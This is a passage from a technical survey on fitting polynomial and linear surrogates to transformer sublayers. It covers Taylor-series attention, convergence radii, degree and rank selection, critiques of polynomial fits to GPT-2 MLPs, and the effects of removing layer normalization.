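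These four parts have degrees 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the expansion contains both even and odd degrees. The last part depends only on position and sets a fixed base pattern. Expanding around that pattern makes the leading term a weighted average, which is the linear, time-varying filter of the previous section.

Llama models instead rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the score remains a product of two vectors and the symmetry still holds. RMSNorm also preserves the symmetry, because its divisor is the same for a vector and its negative. In a model with these features and no biases, the attention sublayer has no even-degree terms, even when the investigator records the inputs before normalization. In GPT-2, the learned shift $\beta$ in layer normalization breaks the symmetry for inputs recorded at that point.

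### Accuracy and convergence

With two positions, the head depends only on the score difference $\Delta$. The weight on the first position is

$$\frac1{1+e^{-\Delta}}=\frac12+\frac\Delta4-\frac{\Delta^3}{48}+\frac{\Delta^5}{480}-\dots$$

The table compares the truncated series with the exact weight. All values come from this formula.

| Scores | First order | Third order | Fifth order | Exact weight |
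|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.750 | 0.729 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 2 and 0 | 1.000 | 0.833 | 0.900 | 0.881 |
| 4 and 0 | 1.500 | 0.167 | 2.300 | 0.982 |

The cubic surrogate closely approximates softmax attention for scores of 1 and 0. For scores of 4 and 0, it gives weights of 1.5 and −0.5, which no longer describe an average, and adding further terms increases the error.

The series fails there because the exact weight becomes infinite at the imaginary values $\Delta=\pm i\pi$, and a power series around zero converges only up to the nearest such point. It therefore converges only for score differences below $\pi$, where the larger weight is at most 0.959. With more positions, the limit is set by the complex value of $t$ nearest zero at which the sum $\sum_j e^{ts_j}$ is zero. Roheda and colleagues find the same kind of limit for their denoiser. If the highest and lowest scores differ by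 less than $\pi$, the terms of this sum cannot cancel for any $|t|\le1$, so the series converges for any number of positions.

A wider range of scores can make the series useless in practice even where it still converges. Suppose that one of 1,024 positions has a higher score than the others, which all score the same. The series in that position's lead over the others converges for leads up to 7.6, where the position receives about two thirds of the attention. At a lead of 6.9 it receives half, but the first-order approximation gives it a weight of only 0.008.

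Failure to converge is a poor indicator of how nonlinear the head is. A previous-token head with a constant, sharply focused pattern is exactly linear, yet its scores can lie far outside the radius of convergence. The problem is caused by expanding around equal scores, and expanding around the head's average scores instead helps. With two positions and an average score difference of 4, the new series converges when the difference is within 5.1 of that average.

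Fitting the coefficients to data avoids much of the problem, as it did for GELU neurons. In the matching head, the letters take only two values, so a fitted cubic reproduces the head exactly for any $c$, whereas the Taylor coefficient is about three times too large at $c=3$. Fitting helps less when scores vary continuously. If $\Delta$ is normal with mean zero and a very large variance, the weight is nearly always 0 or 1, and the best straight line in $\Delta$ explains 64 percent of the weight's variance. Adding a cubic term in $\Delta$ raises this to only 74 percent and makes the surrogate's degree seven in the inputs. Low-degree surrogates should therefore suit heads that spread their attention, such as those in the first steps of training, much better than heads that attend to one match.

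### Why no nonlinear polynomial is exact

Roheda and colleagues prove that if a softmax attention layer agrees with a polynomial on any open set of inputs, however small, the layer is affine. The result allows any number of heads and includes the skip connection. For one head, suppose that the output equals a polynomial $g$ of the inputs. Multiplying by the normalizing sum gives

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(v_j-g)=0 .$$

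The scores are polynomials, so if the difference between two of them is not constant, their exponentials grow at different rates, and polynomial factors cannot make them cancel. The equation must therefore hold separately for each group of positions whose scores differ only by constants. Within a group, $g$ is an average of the values with constant weights, so $g$ is affine.

The proposition is consistent with the series above, which has a cubic term and converges near equal scores, because that series has infinitely many terms and its sum equals no polynomial. Similarly, the series $1+x+x^2+\dots$ converges to $1/(1-x)$ for $|x|<1$, although the function matches no polynomial on any interval. The proposition rules out an exact match with a finite number of terms, but polynomials can still approximate a head as closely as the investigator likes on any bounded set of inputs.

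Roheda and colleagues go further and write that attention "contributes no polynomial nonlinearity" and that a transformer block therefore needs its activation function. This is misleading if it suggests that attention does not multiply inputs together, since half of the matching head's variance comes from a product of three inputs. By the same standard, a GELU neuron would contribute no polynomial nonlinearity either, because GELU does not equal a polynomial on any open set. Their appendix acknowledges this limitation for MLP activations in general. They leave open whether a stack of several attention layers could equal a nonlinear polynomial, and they only conjecture that attention approximates their denoiser less efficiently than polynomial layers do.

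A second proposition covers every layer whose weights are nonnegative and sum to one, however the layer computes them. A weighted average cannot be longer than the longest vector in it, so the output grows at most linearly with the input. If such a layer equals a polynomial on the whole input space, that polynomial must therefore be affine. Equality on an open set is not enough here. For example, two-position weights of $\tfrac12\pm\tfrac\Delta4$, clipped between 0 and 1, give a layer that is exactly cubic wherever $|\Delta|<2$.

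Unnormalized attention is the exception. Without the exponential and the division, the sublayer computes

$$\sum_j\big(x_i^{\top}Mx_j\big)\,W_{OV}x_j ,$$

which is exactly cubic. The price is that nothing keeps the output within the range of the values. Doubling the inputs multiplies it by eight, and it can grow with the number of positions.

### ReLU attention as a cubic spline

Lai, Lim and Liu (2024) show in *Attention Is a Smoothed Cubic Spline* that attention is piecewise cubic if a ReLU replaces the softmax. Each value's weight is then its score if that is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no score changes sign, the output is a fixed sum of scores times values, which is cubic in the input. The pieces meet where a score is zero. This result extends the earlier description of a ReLU MLP as piecewise affine. A stack of $t$ layers that combine ReLU attention with a ReLU MLP is piecewise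 polynomial of degree up to $3^t$. Lai and colleagues also show that, if a conjecture from 1956 holds, such a stack can represent every continuous piecewise polynomial function.

The word "smoothed" in the title refers to putting the softmax back, but this changes much more than the function's smoothness. Adding 5 to every score leaves a softmax head unchanged but greatly changes a ReLU head. If all scores are −1, the softmax averages the values, while the ReLU outputs zero. Lai and colleagues call softmax a poor proxy for ReLU and recommend softplus, a smooth function that resembles ReLU. They also leave out layer normalization, which does not fit their framework. Their theorem is therefore about a different sublayer and doesn't show that a trained softmax head is approximately piecewise cubic.

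### Taylor-series attention

Some versions of linear attention, the fixed-memory method described earlier, expand only the exponential. *Expanding Attention* (Huang, 2026) replaces $e^{s_j}$ with its Taylor polynomial in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax. The output is a ratio of two polynomials, so it is not a Volterra series, and it behaves differently for large scores. For scores of 4 and 0, polynomials of order one, three and five give first-position weights of 0.833, 0.959 and 0.977, which approach the exact value of 0.982. The series for the whole head gave 1.5, 0.167 and 2.3 at the same orders.

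The ratio has its own weakness, because it changes when all the scores shift by the same amount. For scores of 0 and −4, the first-order polynomial replaces $e^{-4}\approx0.018$ with −3, and the weights become −0.5 and 1.5, so the lower-scoring position gets the larger weight. When the scores average to zero, the first-order denominator is constant and the ratio equals the average plus the covariance term. In one of Huang's tests, 13.7 percent of the approximated exponentials were negative at first order and 5.2 percent at third order. None were negative at second or fourth order, because even-order Taylor polynomials of the exponential are always positive.

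Huang measured the error against exact softmax attention on random vectors, with 16-dimensional queries and keys and 2,048 positions.

| Highest power of the score | Numbers stored per head | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,105 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 9,945 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 62,985 | 0.00004 |
| 4 | 314,925 | 0.000003 |
| 5 | 1,322,685 | 0.0000002 |

These errors are small mainly because the test is easy. Huang scaled every query and key to length 1 and divided their dot product by 2, so no score could exceed 0.5 in size. Random vectors in 16 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the typical score is about 0.125. If the values are random with mean zero, even averaging them without using the scores would give an error of only about 12 percent.

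In a smaller test without the scaling, where scores reached 5.57, the error was 11 percent with powers up to four and 14 percent with powers up to five. The exponential's series converges for every score but needs more terms for large ones, which contradicts Huang's explanation that the scores exceeded the radius of convergence. The problem was already known in 2020, when *Higher Order Linear Transformer*, which used powers up to two, normalized the queries and keys to keep the scores near zero.

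Heinsen and Kozachkov (2026), in *Self-Attention at Constant Cost per Token via Symmetry-Aware Taylor Approximation*, report that Taylor terms up to the third power reproduce attention to roughly the precision of 16-bit arithmetic on sequences of up to 100,000 tokens. They find this unsurprising because the coefficient of $(q\cdot k)^p$ is already tiny at the third power. However, the third-power term can still be large because it also depends on the size of $q\cdot k$. For a scaled score $s$, the term is $s^3/6$, which is 10.7 when $s = 4$. For a head of GPT-2's size, their method would store about 3.1 million numbers.

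Experiments with trained models suggest that matching softmax attention requires higher-order terms. In *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, Mongaras and Larson (2025) trained language models of about 300 million parameters with truncated versions of the exponential. Linear attention, which *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) describes as softmax linearized around zero scores, did clearly worse than softmax. The loss improved as they added powers, and the difference from softmax became negligible with powers up to ten, or degree 21 in the inputs. The tenth-power polynomial gives 99.7 percent of the exponential at a score of 4, but only 58 percent at a score of 10.

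One variant in the same experiments, cosine attention, keeps the products between queries and keys no larger than 1. Adding higher powers did not improve it, as Mongaras and Larson would expect for such small products, and it remained worse than softmax. Keeping scores small makes a short series accurate, but it also seems to remove something that language models use. The models were trained with the truncated exponential from the start, so the result does not establish the order needed to imitate an existing softmax head. Finding that order would require recording the scores of trained heads on text and measuring the error of each truncation on held-out tokens.

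## Choosing the degree, rank and number of branches

The model order of a nonlinear surrogate for a transformer sublayer is hard to choose because the usual selection criteria assume noisy data, and because a surrogate whose degree is too low can fail in the same way as one with too few branches.

### Four kinds of order

| Setting | What it counts | Value for an MLP in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
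| Degree | the most inputs multiplied together in one term | no finite value, because of GELU |
| Rank | the separate products or powers that make up all terms of one degree | at most 3,072 at each degree |
| Number of branches | the one-variable curves | 3,072 |
| Memory length | the earlier positions that affect the output | 0 |

Degree and rank can vary independently. *CP-MLPs* (Arefin, Heidari and colleagues, 2026) expands gated MLPs into powers of their inputs and finds that each hidden unit contributes one term at every degree. The activation function determines which degrees occur, and the number of units limits the rank at each degree. The same holds for a plain GELU MLP. Boix-Adsera proves a converse, that an MLP with activation function $t^p$ can compute any map of degree $p$ and rank $r$ using a width of at most $r$ times a constant that depends only on $p$.

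The rank also depends on whether the building blocks are squares of linear functions or products of two linear functions. Suppose the quadratic part of one output, written as a symmetric matrix, has 10 positive and 6 negative eigenvalues. Arefin and colleagues prove that an exact representation needs 16 squares but only 10 products, because each product can supply one positive and one negative direction.

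A nearly exact fit may need far fewer branches than an exact one. The term $x_1^{k-1}x_2$ requires $k$ pure powers, but two can come as close as the investigator likes. For $k=3$,

$$\frac{(x_1+\varepsilon x_2)^3-x_1^3}{3\varepsilon}=x_1^2x_2+\varepsilon x_1x_2^2+\tfrac13\varepsilon^2x_2^3 .$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces the error but makes the output weights larger, which can slow gradient descent. In experiments by Arefin and colleagues, training loss leveled off when the model had fewer units than an exact fit requires. They warn that such a plateau does not prove a better fit is impossible at that width.

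Memory length matters only for attention. Balogh added the vectors from three tokens on either side to polynomial fits of GPT-2 small's MLPs and saw no improvement, as expected because MLPs have no memory. For attention, memory length and degree together determine the number of terms. Even 50 components at each of 8 positions give 400 inputs and 10.7 million third-degree terms.

### Selection criteria

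Let RSS be the sum of squared errors on the $n$ tokens used for the fit, and $k$ the number of coefficients for one output. With normally distributed errors, the two best-known criteria are, up to a constant,

$$\mathrm{AIC}=n\ln\frac{\mathrm{RSS}}n+2k,\qquad \mathrm{BIC}=n\ln\frac{\mathrm{RSS}}n+k\ln n .$$

Akaike's information criterion (AIC) estimates how well a model will predict new data, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates how probable the model is given the data. With either criterion, the investigator chooses the model with the lowest value. The nested F test, whose formula appeared in the discussion of RESET, compares a model with a larger one that contains it. Held-out error needs no explicit penalty for extra coefficients, because coefficients that fit accidents of the sample worsen predictions on new tokens.

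The next table applies the formulas to one added coefficient and 10,000 tokens. The last column uses the earlier example in which the relevant products have a correlation of 0.3 between neighboring tokens.

| Criterion | Smallest error reduction that justifies the term | Chance of keeping a useless term, independent tokens | Same, correlated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 0.020% | 16% | 30% |
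| F test at 5% | 0.038% | 5% | 15% |
| BIC | 0.092% | 0.2% | 3% |

With a million tokens, even BIC keeps a term that reduces the squared error by only 0.0014 percent. This sensitivity is useful in noisy data when the true model is among the candidates, because BIC then almost certainly selects it in large samples. But no polynomial exactly equals a GELU MLP, so there is no true degree to find.

For a single GELU neuron with a standard normal pre-activation, raising the degree from two to four removes 85 percent of the remaining squared error, from four to six 81 percent, and from six to eight 79 percent. These figures come from Gaussian integrals. Because each increase removes most of the remaining error, every criterion picks the highest available degree when there are plenty of tokens.

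With 768 inputs, the number of tokens limits the choice instead. An affine map has 769 coefficients per output, while a full quadratic has 296,065. Suppose the best full quadratic has half the squared error of the best affine map. If the unexplained part behaves like independent noise, the formulas give the following choices of model.

| Tokens | Held-out error | AIC | BIC | F test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
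| 400,000 | affine | quadratic | affine | quadratic |
| 1,000,000 | quadratic | quadratic | affine | quadratic |
| 10,000,000 | quadratic | quadratic | quadratic | quadratic |

The sublayer is the same in every row, so the selected degree depends as much on the sample as on the sublayer. Selection by held-out error switches to the quadratic at about 591,000 tokens, and selection by BIC switches at about 6.2 million. At 400,000 tokens, AIC selects a quadratic whose error on new text is almost twice that of the affine map, because AIC's penalty assumes far fewer coefficients than tokens. The usual small-sample correction, which replaces $2k$ with $2kn/(n-k-1)$, reverses that choice. The F test correctly finds that the quadratic terms have an effect, but it does not test whether there is enough data to estimate them.

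Held-out error is therefore the best default if the held-out tokens come from separate documents. Splitting tokens at random puts neighbors from the same sentence in both the training and held-out sets, which makes the larger model look better than it is. Balogh resamples whole sequences of 1,024 tokens for the same reason when computing confidence intervals in *Darkness Visible*. Repeating a fit with different random seeds does not replace testing on separate documents. Whipp's scores usually varied by at most 0.001 between seeds, but the seeds changed only the initial weights and the order of the training data. As reported earlier, scores varied far more between blocks of text.

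The choice also depends on what the surrogate is for. Schoukens and Ljung describe validation as "rather subjective and pragmatic". Adding a few products can sharply reduce the rise in perplexity when the surrogate is substituted into the model, while barely improving the fit. In layer 3 of llama-160m, Whipp found that the added products cut this rise from 40 points to 12. An investigator who selects the order by variance explained would probably leave them out.

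### Balogh's polynomial fits

In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh tested whether polynomials can predict the nonlinear remainder in GPT-2 small. From 100,000 tokens, Balogh kept the 10 percent with the largest remainders and reduced each input to its 50 leading principal components, which account for over 95 percent of the input variance. Balogh then used ridge regression on polynomial features to predict a compressed version of the remainder, fitting on 70 percent of the selected tokens (about 7,000) and testing on the rest.

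For degrees two to seven, the polynomials explained at most 6 percent of the variance at layer 9 and 26 percent at layer 11. According to the abstract, the fits "never exceed" 0.06 for highly nonlinear layers, but this is true only of layer 9. By Balogh's measure, the average length of the remainder, layer 11 is the most nonlinear of the 12. Layer 9 is more nonlinear than layer 11 only when the remainder is measured as a share of the output's variance, as in Whipp's survey.

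A GELU MLP is a smooth function, and polynomials of high enough degree can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set. Balogh's conclusion that the nonlinearity is "not a mixture of smooth functions" and that on-off switching explains the failure therefore cannot be literally right. The claim worth testing is that no low-degree polynomial predicts the remainder well, but the number of terms makes this hard to test with 7,000 tokens.

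The paper does not state whether the features included products of different components or only powers of single ones. The table gives the number of terms in each case, counting the constant. The third column gives a derived score for a target that is a polynomial of the stated degree, spread evenly over all the terms. The score assumes uncorrelated terms of equal variance and a very small ridge penalty.

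| Highest degree | Terms with all products | Expected held-out score for an exact polynomial | Terms with single powers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,326 | 1.00 | 101 |
| 3 | 23,426 | 0.30 | 151 |
| 4 | 316,251 | 0.02 | 201 |
| 5 | 3,478,761 | 0.002 | 251 |
| 7 | 264,385,836 | 0.00003 | 351 |

If Balogh included all products, the fits above degree two had more coefficients than tokens. Even if the function were exactly a degree-four polynomial, the degree-four fit would score only about 0.02 under these assumptions, so a low score at that degree is weak evidence about the function. The degree-two fit would still be informative. If the unexplained part behaves like noise, a held-out score of 0.06 with 1,326 terms means that the best quadratic in these components explains about 24 percent of the remainder. Explaining the rest would then require higher degrees or directions outside the 50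 components.

If Balogh used only powers of single components, there were enough tokens but the features were too narrow. Suppose a neuron computes $(w\cdot x)^2$, where $w$ points in a random direction among 50 independent Gaussian components. On average, the squares of the components account for $3/52$, or about 6 percent, of its variance, and the products of different components account for the rest. A purely quadratic remainder built from many such neurons with random signs would therefore also score about 0.06. The match with layer 9 is probably a coincidence, but the example shows that a score this low doesn't necessarily imply a high degree.

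Two details suggest, but don't prove, that the features were single powers. First, a degree-seven fit with all products would need a feature matrix of about 15 terabytes, unless Balogh used a kernel method that avoids building it. Second, when Balogh varied the number of components from 10 to 100 in a cubic fit at layer 9, the score stayed between 0.038 and 0.043 at the standard ridge penalty. With all products, the number of terms would have risen from 286 to 176,851, which would normally affect the score. With single powers, it would have risen only from 31 to 301.

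Balogh also divided the tokens into clusters and fitted a cubic to each. None of the five clustering methods had a positive average score, and the best single cluster scored 0.021. When Balogh split function words into 2 to 16 groups, adding groups improved the fit on the training tokens, but the validation scores stayed negative. This usually happens when each group has too few tokens to estimate its coefficients, so the result is weak evidence against smooth structure within the clusters.

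Paragraph breaks at layer 11 were an exception. A cubic explained 45 percent of their remainder on validation tokens, and using its prediction in the model changed perplexity by only 0.1 percent. The fits show that this kind of polynomial, estimated from a few thousand tokens, is a poor surrogate for layer 9, but they don't show whether the cause is high degree, high rank, missing directions or too little data.

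### Whipp's bilinear probe

Whipp added 16 trainable products to the fixed affine map of each of the 36 MLPs in the linear survey. Each product has two input directions and one output direction, so the 16 products add about 37,000 parameters per MLP. The median gain in variance explained was below 0.01, and the gains were unrelated overall to the size of the nonlinear remainder. The correlation was close to zero in GPT-2 and llama-160m, and 0.46 in Pythia-160m, mostly because of layers 1 and 2. In GPT-2's most nonlinear layers, where the remainder exceeds 70 percent of the variance, the products added at most 0.008.

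The training method could bias these gains in either direction. Whipp used held-out tokens to decide when to stop training, so the gain could not be negative. If Whipp also computed the final score on those tokens, the gains are slightly too high. But gradient descent may not have found the best 16 products, which would make the gains too low.

The more serious limitation is that the probe restricts degree and rank together, so either restriction could cause a failure. The next table shows this for four artificial sublayers of ReLU neurons. The neurons have uncorrelated Gaussian pre-activations with variance 1 and contribute equally along different output directions. Each entry is the approximate share of the nonlinear remainder that a surrogate could recover, derived from the one-neuron variance shares given earlier.

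| Artificial sublayer | 16 products | Quadratic of any rank | 16 branches with the exact curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, mean 0 | 88% | 88% | 100% |
| 16 neurons, mean −2 | 28% | 28% | 100% |
| 3,072 neurons, mean 0 | 0.5% | 88% | 0.5% |
| 3,072 neurons, mean −2 | 0.1% | 28% | 0.5% |

Of the last two sublayers, one has a remainder that is almost entirely quadratic, while the other has a remainder that is mostly of higher degree and neurons that are each active on only 2 percent of inputs. But 16 products would raise the total variance explained by similar amounts, 0.0012 in the first and 0.0013 in the second. Whipp's probe could not distinguish thousands of rarely active neurons from thousands of ordinary ones.

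The table also suggests that a large number of branches more likely explains the small gains, because sixteen neurons with mean −2 would have produced a clear gain despite their high degree. The argument is weaker for a mean of −3, where the quadratic share of the remainder falls to about 5 percent.

A second experiment by Whipp supports the same conclusion. Whipp trained a network with 768 GELU neurons, a quarter of the width of GPT-2's MLPs, to imitate four of the MLPs. The last column is calculated from Whipp's scores.

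| MLP | Affine map | Affine map and 16 products | 768 GELU neurons | Share of remainder recovered by the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 0.954 | 0.956 | 0.960 | 13% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 0.736 | 0.746 | 0.768 | 12% |
| llama-160m, layer 1 | 0.402 | 0.475 | 0.483 | 14% |
| llama-160m, layer 10 | 0.527 | 0.539 | 0.585 | 12% |

A network of 768 GELU neurons recovered only about an eighth of the remainder, even though GELU neurons have no upper limit on degree. If a few dozen sharply curved branches produced most of that remainder, the network should have done much better. Adding 16 products to each of the network's two linear maps raised the scores by at most 0.003.

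However, the network had no separate linear path, so it had to use some of its neurons to reproduce the affine map. It also had 1.2 million parameters but only about 24,000 training tokens. These limitations could partly explain the low scores.

Whipp proposes raising the degree of the probe to three or more, to distinguish higher-order products from non-polynomial computation. This would be informative if the fit improved, but if the rank stayed at 16 and the fit failed again, the result would be as ambiguous as before.

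### Varying degree and rank separately

An investigator with the weights can vary one setting while leaving the other unrestricted. The following proposed procedure for a GELU MLP in GPT-2 small is derived from the MLP's formula.

1. Divide whole documents into sets for fitting, choosing the order and final testing. Fit the best linear approximation and record its score.
2. To vary the degree, keep the input directions of all 3,072 neurons but replace GELU with powers of each pre-activation, up to degree $D$. Fit the output weights by ridge regression.
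3. To vary the number of branches, add $m$ of the original neurons, with GELU intact, to an affine map. Choose them on the fitting documents and refit the affine map and the output weights. Increase $m$ from 16 to 3,072, where the fit becomes exact.
4. Train surrogates that restrict both settings, for example with degrees 2, 3, 4 and 6 and ranks 16, 64, 256 and 1,024.
5. Repeat the fits with half of the tokens. If the scores drop noticeably, the sample is still limiting the result.
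6. Choose the smallest surrogate that meets a tolerance set in advance for both variance explained and substitution cost.

The second step avoids the rapid growth in the number of terms. It needs $769+3{,}072(D-1)$ coefficients per output at degree $D$, which is 3,841 at degree two and 16,129 at degree six. If the unexplained variance behaves like noise, estimation error would increase it by about 9 percent at degree six with 200,000 tokens. Hermite polynomials of the standardized pre-activations are better features than raw powers.

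For Gaussian inputs, the degree-two fit in this step approaches the best quadratic of any rank as the sample grows. Belrose and Rigg's closed-form quadratic has no sampling error, so it can be used to check the fit. On real text, a quadratic with other input directions could do better, so the score from the second step is a lower bound on the best quadratic's score.

The third step may overestimate how many branches are needed, since one new branch could replace several similar neurons. Training a surrogate, as in the fourth step, can find such branches, but it may stop at a poor solution. If a trained surrogate with 256 branches does worse than 256 of the original neurons, the optimizer has failed to find a better solution that was available.

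A synthetic sublayer of known structure can test the whole procedure. The investigator builds four targets that combine low or high degree with low or high rank, and feeds them the vectors recorded from GPT-2, so their inputs have the same uneven variance that slowed Whipp's linear fits. The investigator scales the nonlinear part so that each target has the same linear recoverability as the real MLP, and uses the same number of tokens and training steps as for the real MLP. If the rank-16 probe fails on a target made from an affine map and 16 products, its failure on the real MLP is not evidence of that MLP's degree or rank.

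The bilinear layers that Pearce and colleagues trained would make a more realistic control. Their degree is exactly two, their weights are learned, and they process real text. If 16 products recovered as little of the nonlinear remainder in these layers as in GPT-2, Whipp's small gains would not be evidence of high degree.

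## What the fitted models say about where nonlinear computation happens

A surrogate's order describes the shape of a function, not how much the function contributes. If one MLP fits an affine map and another needs a surrogate with a high degree or many branches, that doesn't necessarily mean the second MLP is where the model does its nonlinear computation. The bilinear layers described earlier have only degree two but work about as well as SwiGLU in small language models, while a rarely active neuron needs a high degree even if its output is too small to matter.

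The size of the nonlinear remainder indicates more directly where nonlinear computation happens, but two measurements of it in the same model point to different layers.

### Two depth profiles of GPT-2 small

Balogh and Whipp both fitted the best linear approximation to every MLP in GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text. Balogh reports the average length of the remainder, the part of the output that the approximation misses, which rises with every layer from 8.2 at layer 1 to 44.1 at layer 11, the last. Whipp instead reports the remainder's variance as a share of the output's variance. This share peaks at 0.78 in layer 8 and is only 0.29 in layer 11, so by this measure eight other layers are more nonlinear than the last one.

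The size of the MLPs' outputs accounts for the disagreement. If $\rho$ is the typical length of the remainder and $s$ is the typical distance of the output from its mean, the unexplained share is about $(\rho/s)^2$. Dividing Balogh's lengths by the square root of Whipp's shares therefore gives roughly the output size of each layer, shown in the last column.

| Layer | Average length of the remainder | Unexplained share of variance | Output size (derived) |
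|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 0.05 | 37 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 0.35 | 20 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 0.60 | 18 |
| 8 | 22.8 | 0.78 | 26 |
| 10 | 35.9 | 0.33 | 62 |
| 11 | 44.1 | 0.29 | 82 |

Layer 11's output vectors are about three times as long as layer 8's, so its remainder is twice as long even though it is a much smaller share of the output. The derived sizes are approximate because the two studies used different samples, but the last one agrees with Balogh's separate measurement of layer 11, in which output lengths average about 86 across all tokens.

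The same calculation gives a size of 180 for layer 2, where Whipp's affine map explains 99.6 percent of the variance with essentially one direction. The first token of each text window may be responsible. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) report in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that the residual stream in GPT-2 Medium reaches a length of about 3,600 at the first position, close to ten times its length elsewhere. Whipp used windows of 128 tokens, so an output of about 2,000 on the first token alone would be enough to produce the 180. If this explanation is right, the score of the most linear MLP in the survey comes from fewer than 1 percent of the tokens. Refitting the map without the first positions would test this.

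Balogh's remainder grows 5.4-fold from layer 1 to layer 11, but the residual stream it joins also grows. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the stream's length increases 4.3-fold across the layers it analyzes in GPT-2 small. If the two layer ranges roughly match, the remainder grows by only about a quarter relative to the stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a reason for the larger outputs. The sum of $L$ independent vectors of length 1 has a typical length of $\sqrt L$, so a later sublayer has to write a longer vector to change the stream by the same proportion.

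Balogh uses the rising lengths as evidence that the model works in phases, with layers 0 to 3 processing most tokens almost linearly and layers 7 to 11 making decisions. But layer 3 is more nonlinear than layer 11 by Whipp's measure, and much of the rise in length reflects the growth of the residual stream, so the lengths alone are weak evidence for the phases.

### The boundary of the sublayer

Both profiles leave out layer normalization if the recordings start at the MLP's own input. Balogh describes the recorded vectors as the residual stream after attention, but also says that they come from a hook on the MLP, which in standard GPT-2 code receives the stream only after normalization. The difference can be large. Suppose that an MLP is exactly linear in its normalized input $u$, and that the stream before normalization is $x=ru$, where the size $r$ varies independently of $u$ and $u$ has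 mean zero. An affine map from $u$ explains all of the output's variance. The best affine map from $x$ explains only

$$R^2=\frac{(\mathbb{E}[r])^2}{\mathbb{E}[r^2]} .$$

If the standard deviation of $r$ is 30 percent of its mean, this is 0.92. It is 0.65 if one token in 128 is ten times as long as the rest, and 0.93 if one token in 1,024 is. The MLP is the same in every case. Real first tokens may violate the independence assumption, but the example shows that the score can depend on the boundary and the length of the text window.

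Layer normalization can do substantial nonlinear computation in principle. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (2024) shows that a network made only of linear maps and layer normalizations is nonlinear. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) found that in trained image and speech transformers, the earlier normalization layers were mostly linear on real inputs, but normalization could also compress extreme values much like a hyperbolic tangent.

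The best evidence for language models comes from removing the nonlinearity in layer normalization. Heimersheim did this for GPT-2 small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), and Baroni and colleagues extended it to all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation in each normalization with a fixed average, which makes the operation affine, and fine-tuned the model between replacements. As a control, they fine-tuned the original models for the same number of steps with normalization intact. The table gives the loss on held-out web text, in nats per token.

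| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with normalization | Fine-tuned without it | Rise in perplexity from removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.10 | 3.01 | 3.08 | 6.9% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.81 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 2.6% |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.66 | 2.62 | 2.64 | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.51 | 2.6% |

The models without normalization look better than the originals at every size, but they are all slightly worse than the fine-tuned controls, and longer fine-tuning did not close the gap.

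So the models can perform almost as well without this nonlinearity, though the originals may still use it. Removing every normalization at once damaged the models beyond repair. On the Pile, a broader collection of text, GPT-2 XL without normalization had an average loss of 130 nats. A few sequences caused this, since the median loss rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. Leaving out normalization also seems to hurt more when a model trains without it from the start. *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 that normalizes only the inputs to queries and keys, and its final loss was 3.21 to 3.23, compared with 3.03 to 3.06 for the standard design.

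Fine-tuning may have moved some of the nonlinear computation from normalization into the MLPs or attention. Running Whipp's linear fits on both fine-tuned versions of each model could test this. If the MLPs became less linear only in the version without normalization, they probably took over some of the computation that normalization had done.

Some computations combine an MLP with a nonlinear step outside it. The entropy neurons described earlier, for example, depend on the final normalization to adjust a model's confidence. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues replaced each of three such neurons with its average value. This raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without normalization, which was also overconfident. A fit to the MLP alone would miss the nonlinear step through which these neurons act.

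Treating the final normalization as linear also gives poor estimates of what individual attention heads contribute. In GPT-2 small, holding the normalization's divisor fixed produced an average error equal to 49 percent of the heads' average direct effect on the correct token's score. The error was zero in the model without normalization. However, removing normalization did not improve linear estimates of the effect of swapping the residual stream between two prompts. Baroni and colleagues conclude that other nonlinearities limit those estimates.

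### Nonlinearities that cancel

Widening the boundary to include more blocks can make nonlinearity disappear. Cooman, Bronders and colleagues (2016), in *Distortion Contribution Analysis with the Best Linear Approximation*, give the example of an exponential function followed by a logarithm. Each block is nonlinear, and the distortion in the signal passed between them has a tenth of the signal's power, but the final output equals the input exactly. Ranking the two blocks by their own remainders would locate nonlinear computation in a system that is linear overall.

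Their method for electronic circuits avoids this error by following each block's remainder to the system's output. Let $\rho_i$ be the remainder of block $i$, and $T_i$ the linear response of the rest of the system to that block's output. The power of the total distortion is then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\lVert\sum_iT_i\rho_i\Big\rVert^2=\sum_i\mathbb{E}\lVert T_i\rho_i\rVert^2+2\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{E}\big[(T_i\rho_i)\cdot(T_j\rho_j)\big].$$

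The first sum contains each block's direct contribution, and the second contains the correlations between blocks. In the example, the two direct contributions are equal, and the correlation term cancels them.

For the 24 sublayers of GPT-2 small, the formula would have 24 direct terms and 276 correlation terms. An investigator could estimate $T_i$ by fitting linear maps to the later layers. The direct terms would improve on both depth profiles because they weight each remainder by its effect on the output. But later sublayers take the outputs of earlier ones as input, so their remainders are probably correlated, and a ranking that ignores the correlation terms would be unreliable.

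### Replacing several MLPs at once

Replacing several sublayers together tests these interactions directly. Balogh did this in GPT-2 Medium, starting with the MLP in layer 12 and working outward. After each replacement, Balogh froze the linear map and fine-tuned the rest of the model for 50 steps, with another 200 steps at the end.

| MLPs replaced | Perplexity after fine-tuning | Change from the original |
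|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.17 | none |
| 1 | 24.79 | −8.8% |
| 2 | 24.65 | −9.3% |
| 4 | 25.97 | −4.4% |
| 5 | 27.17 | 0.0% |
| 8 | 32.78 | +20.6% |
| 12 | 46.71 | +71.9% |

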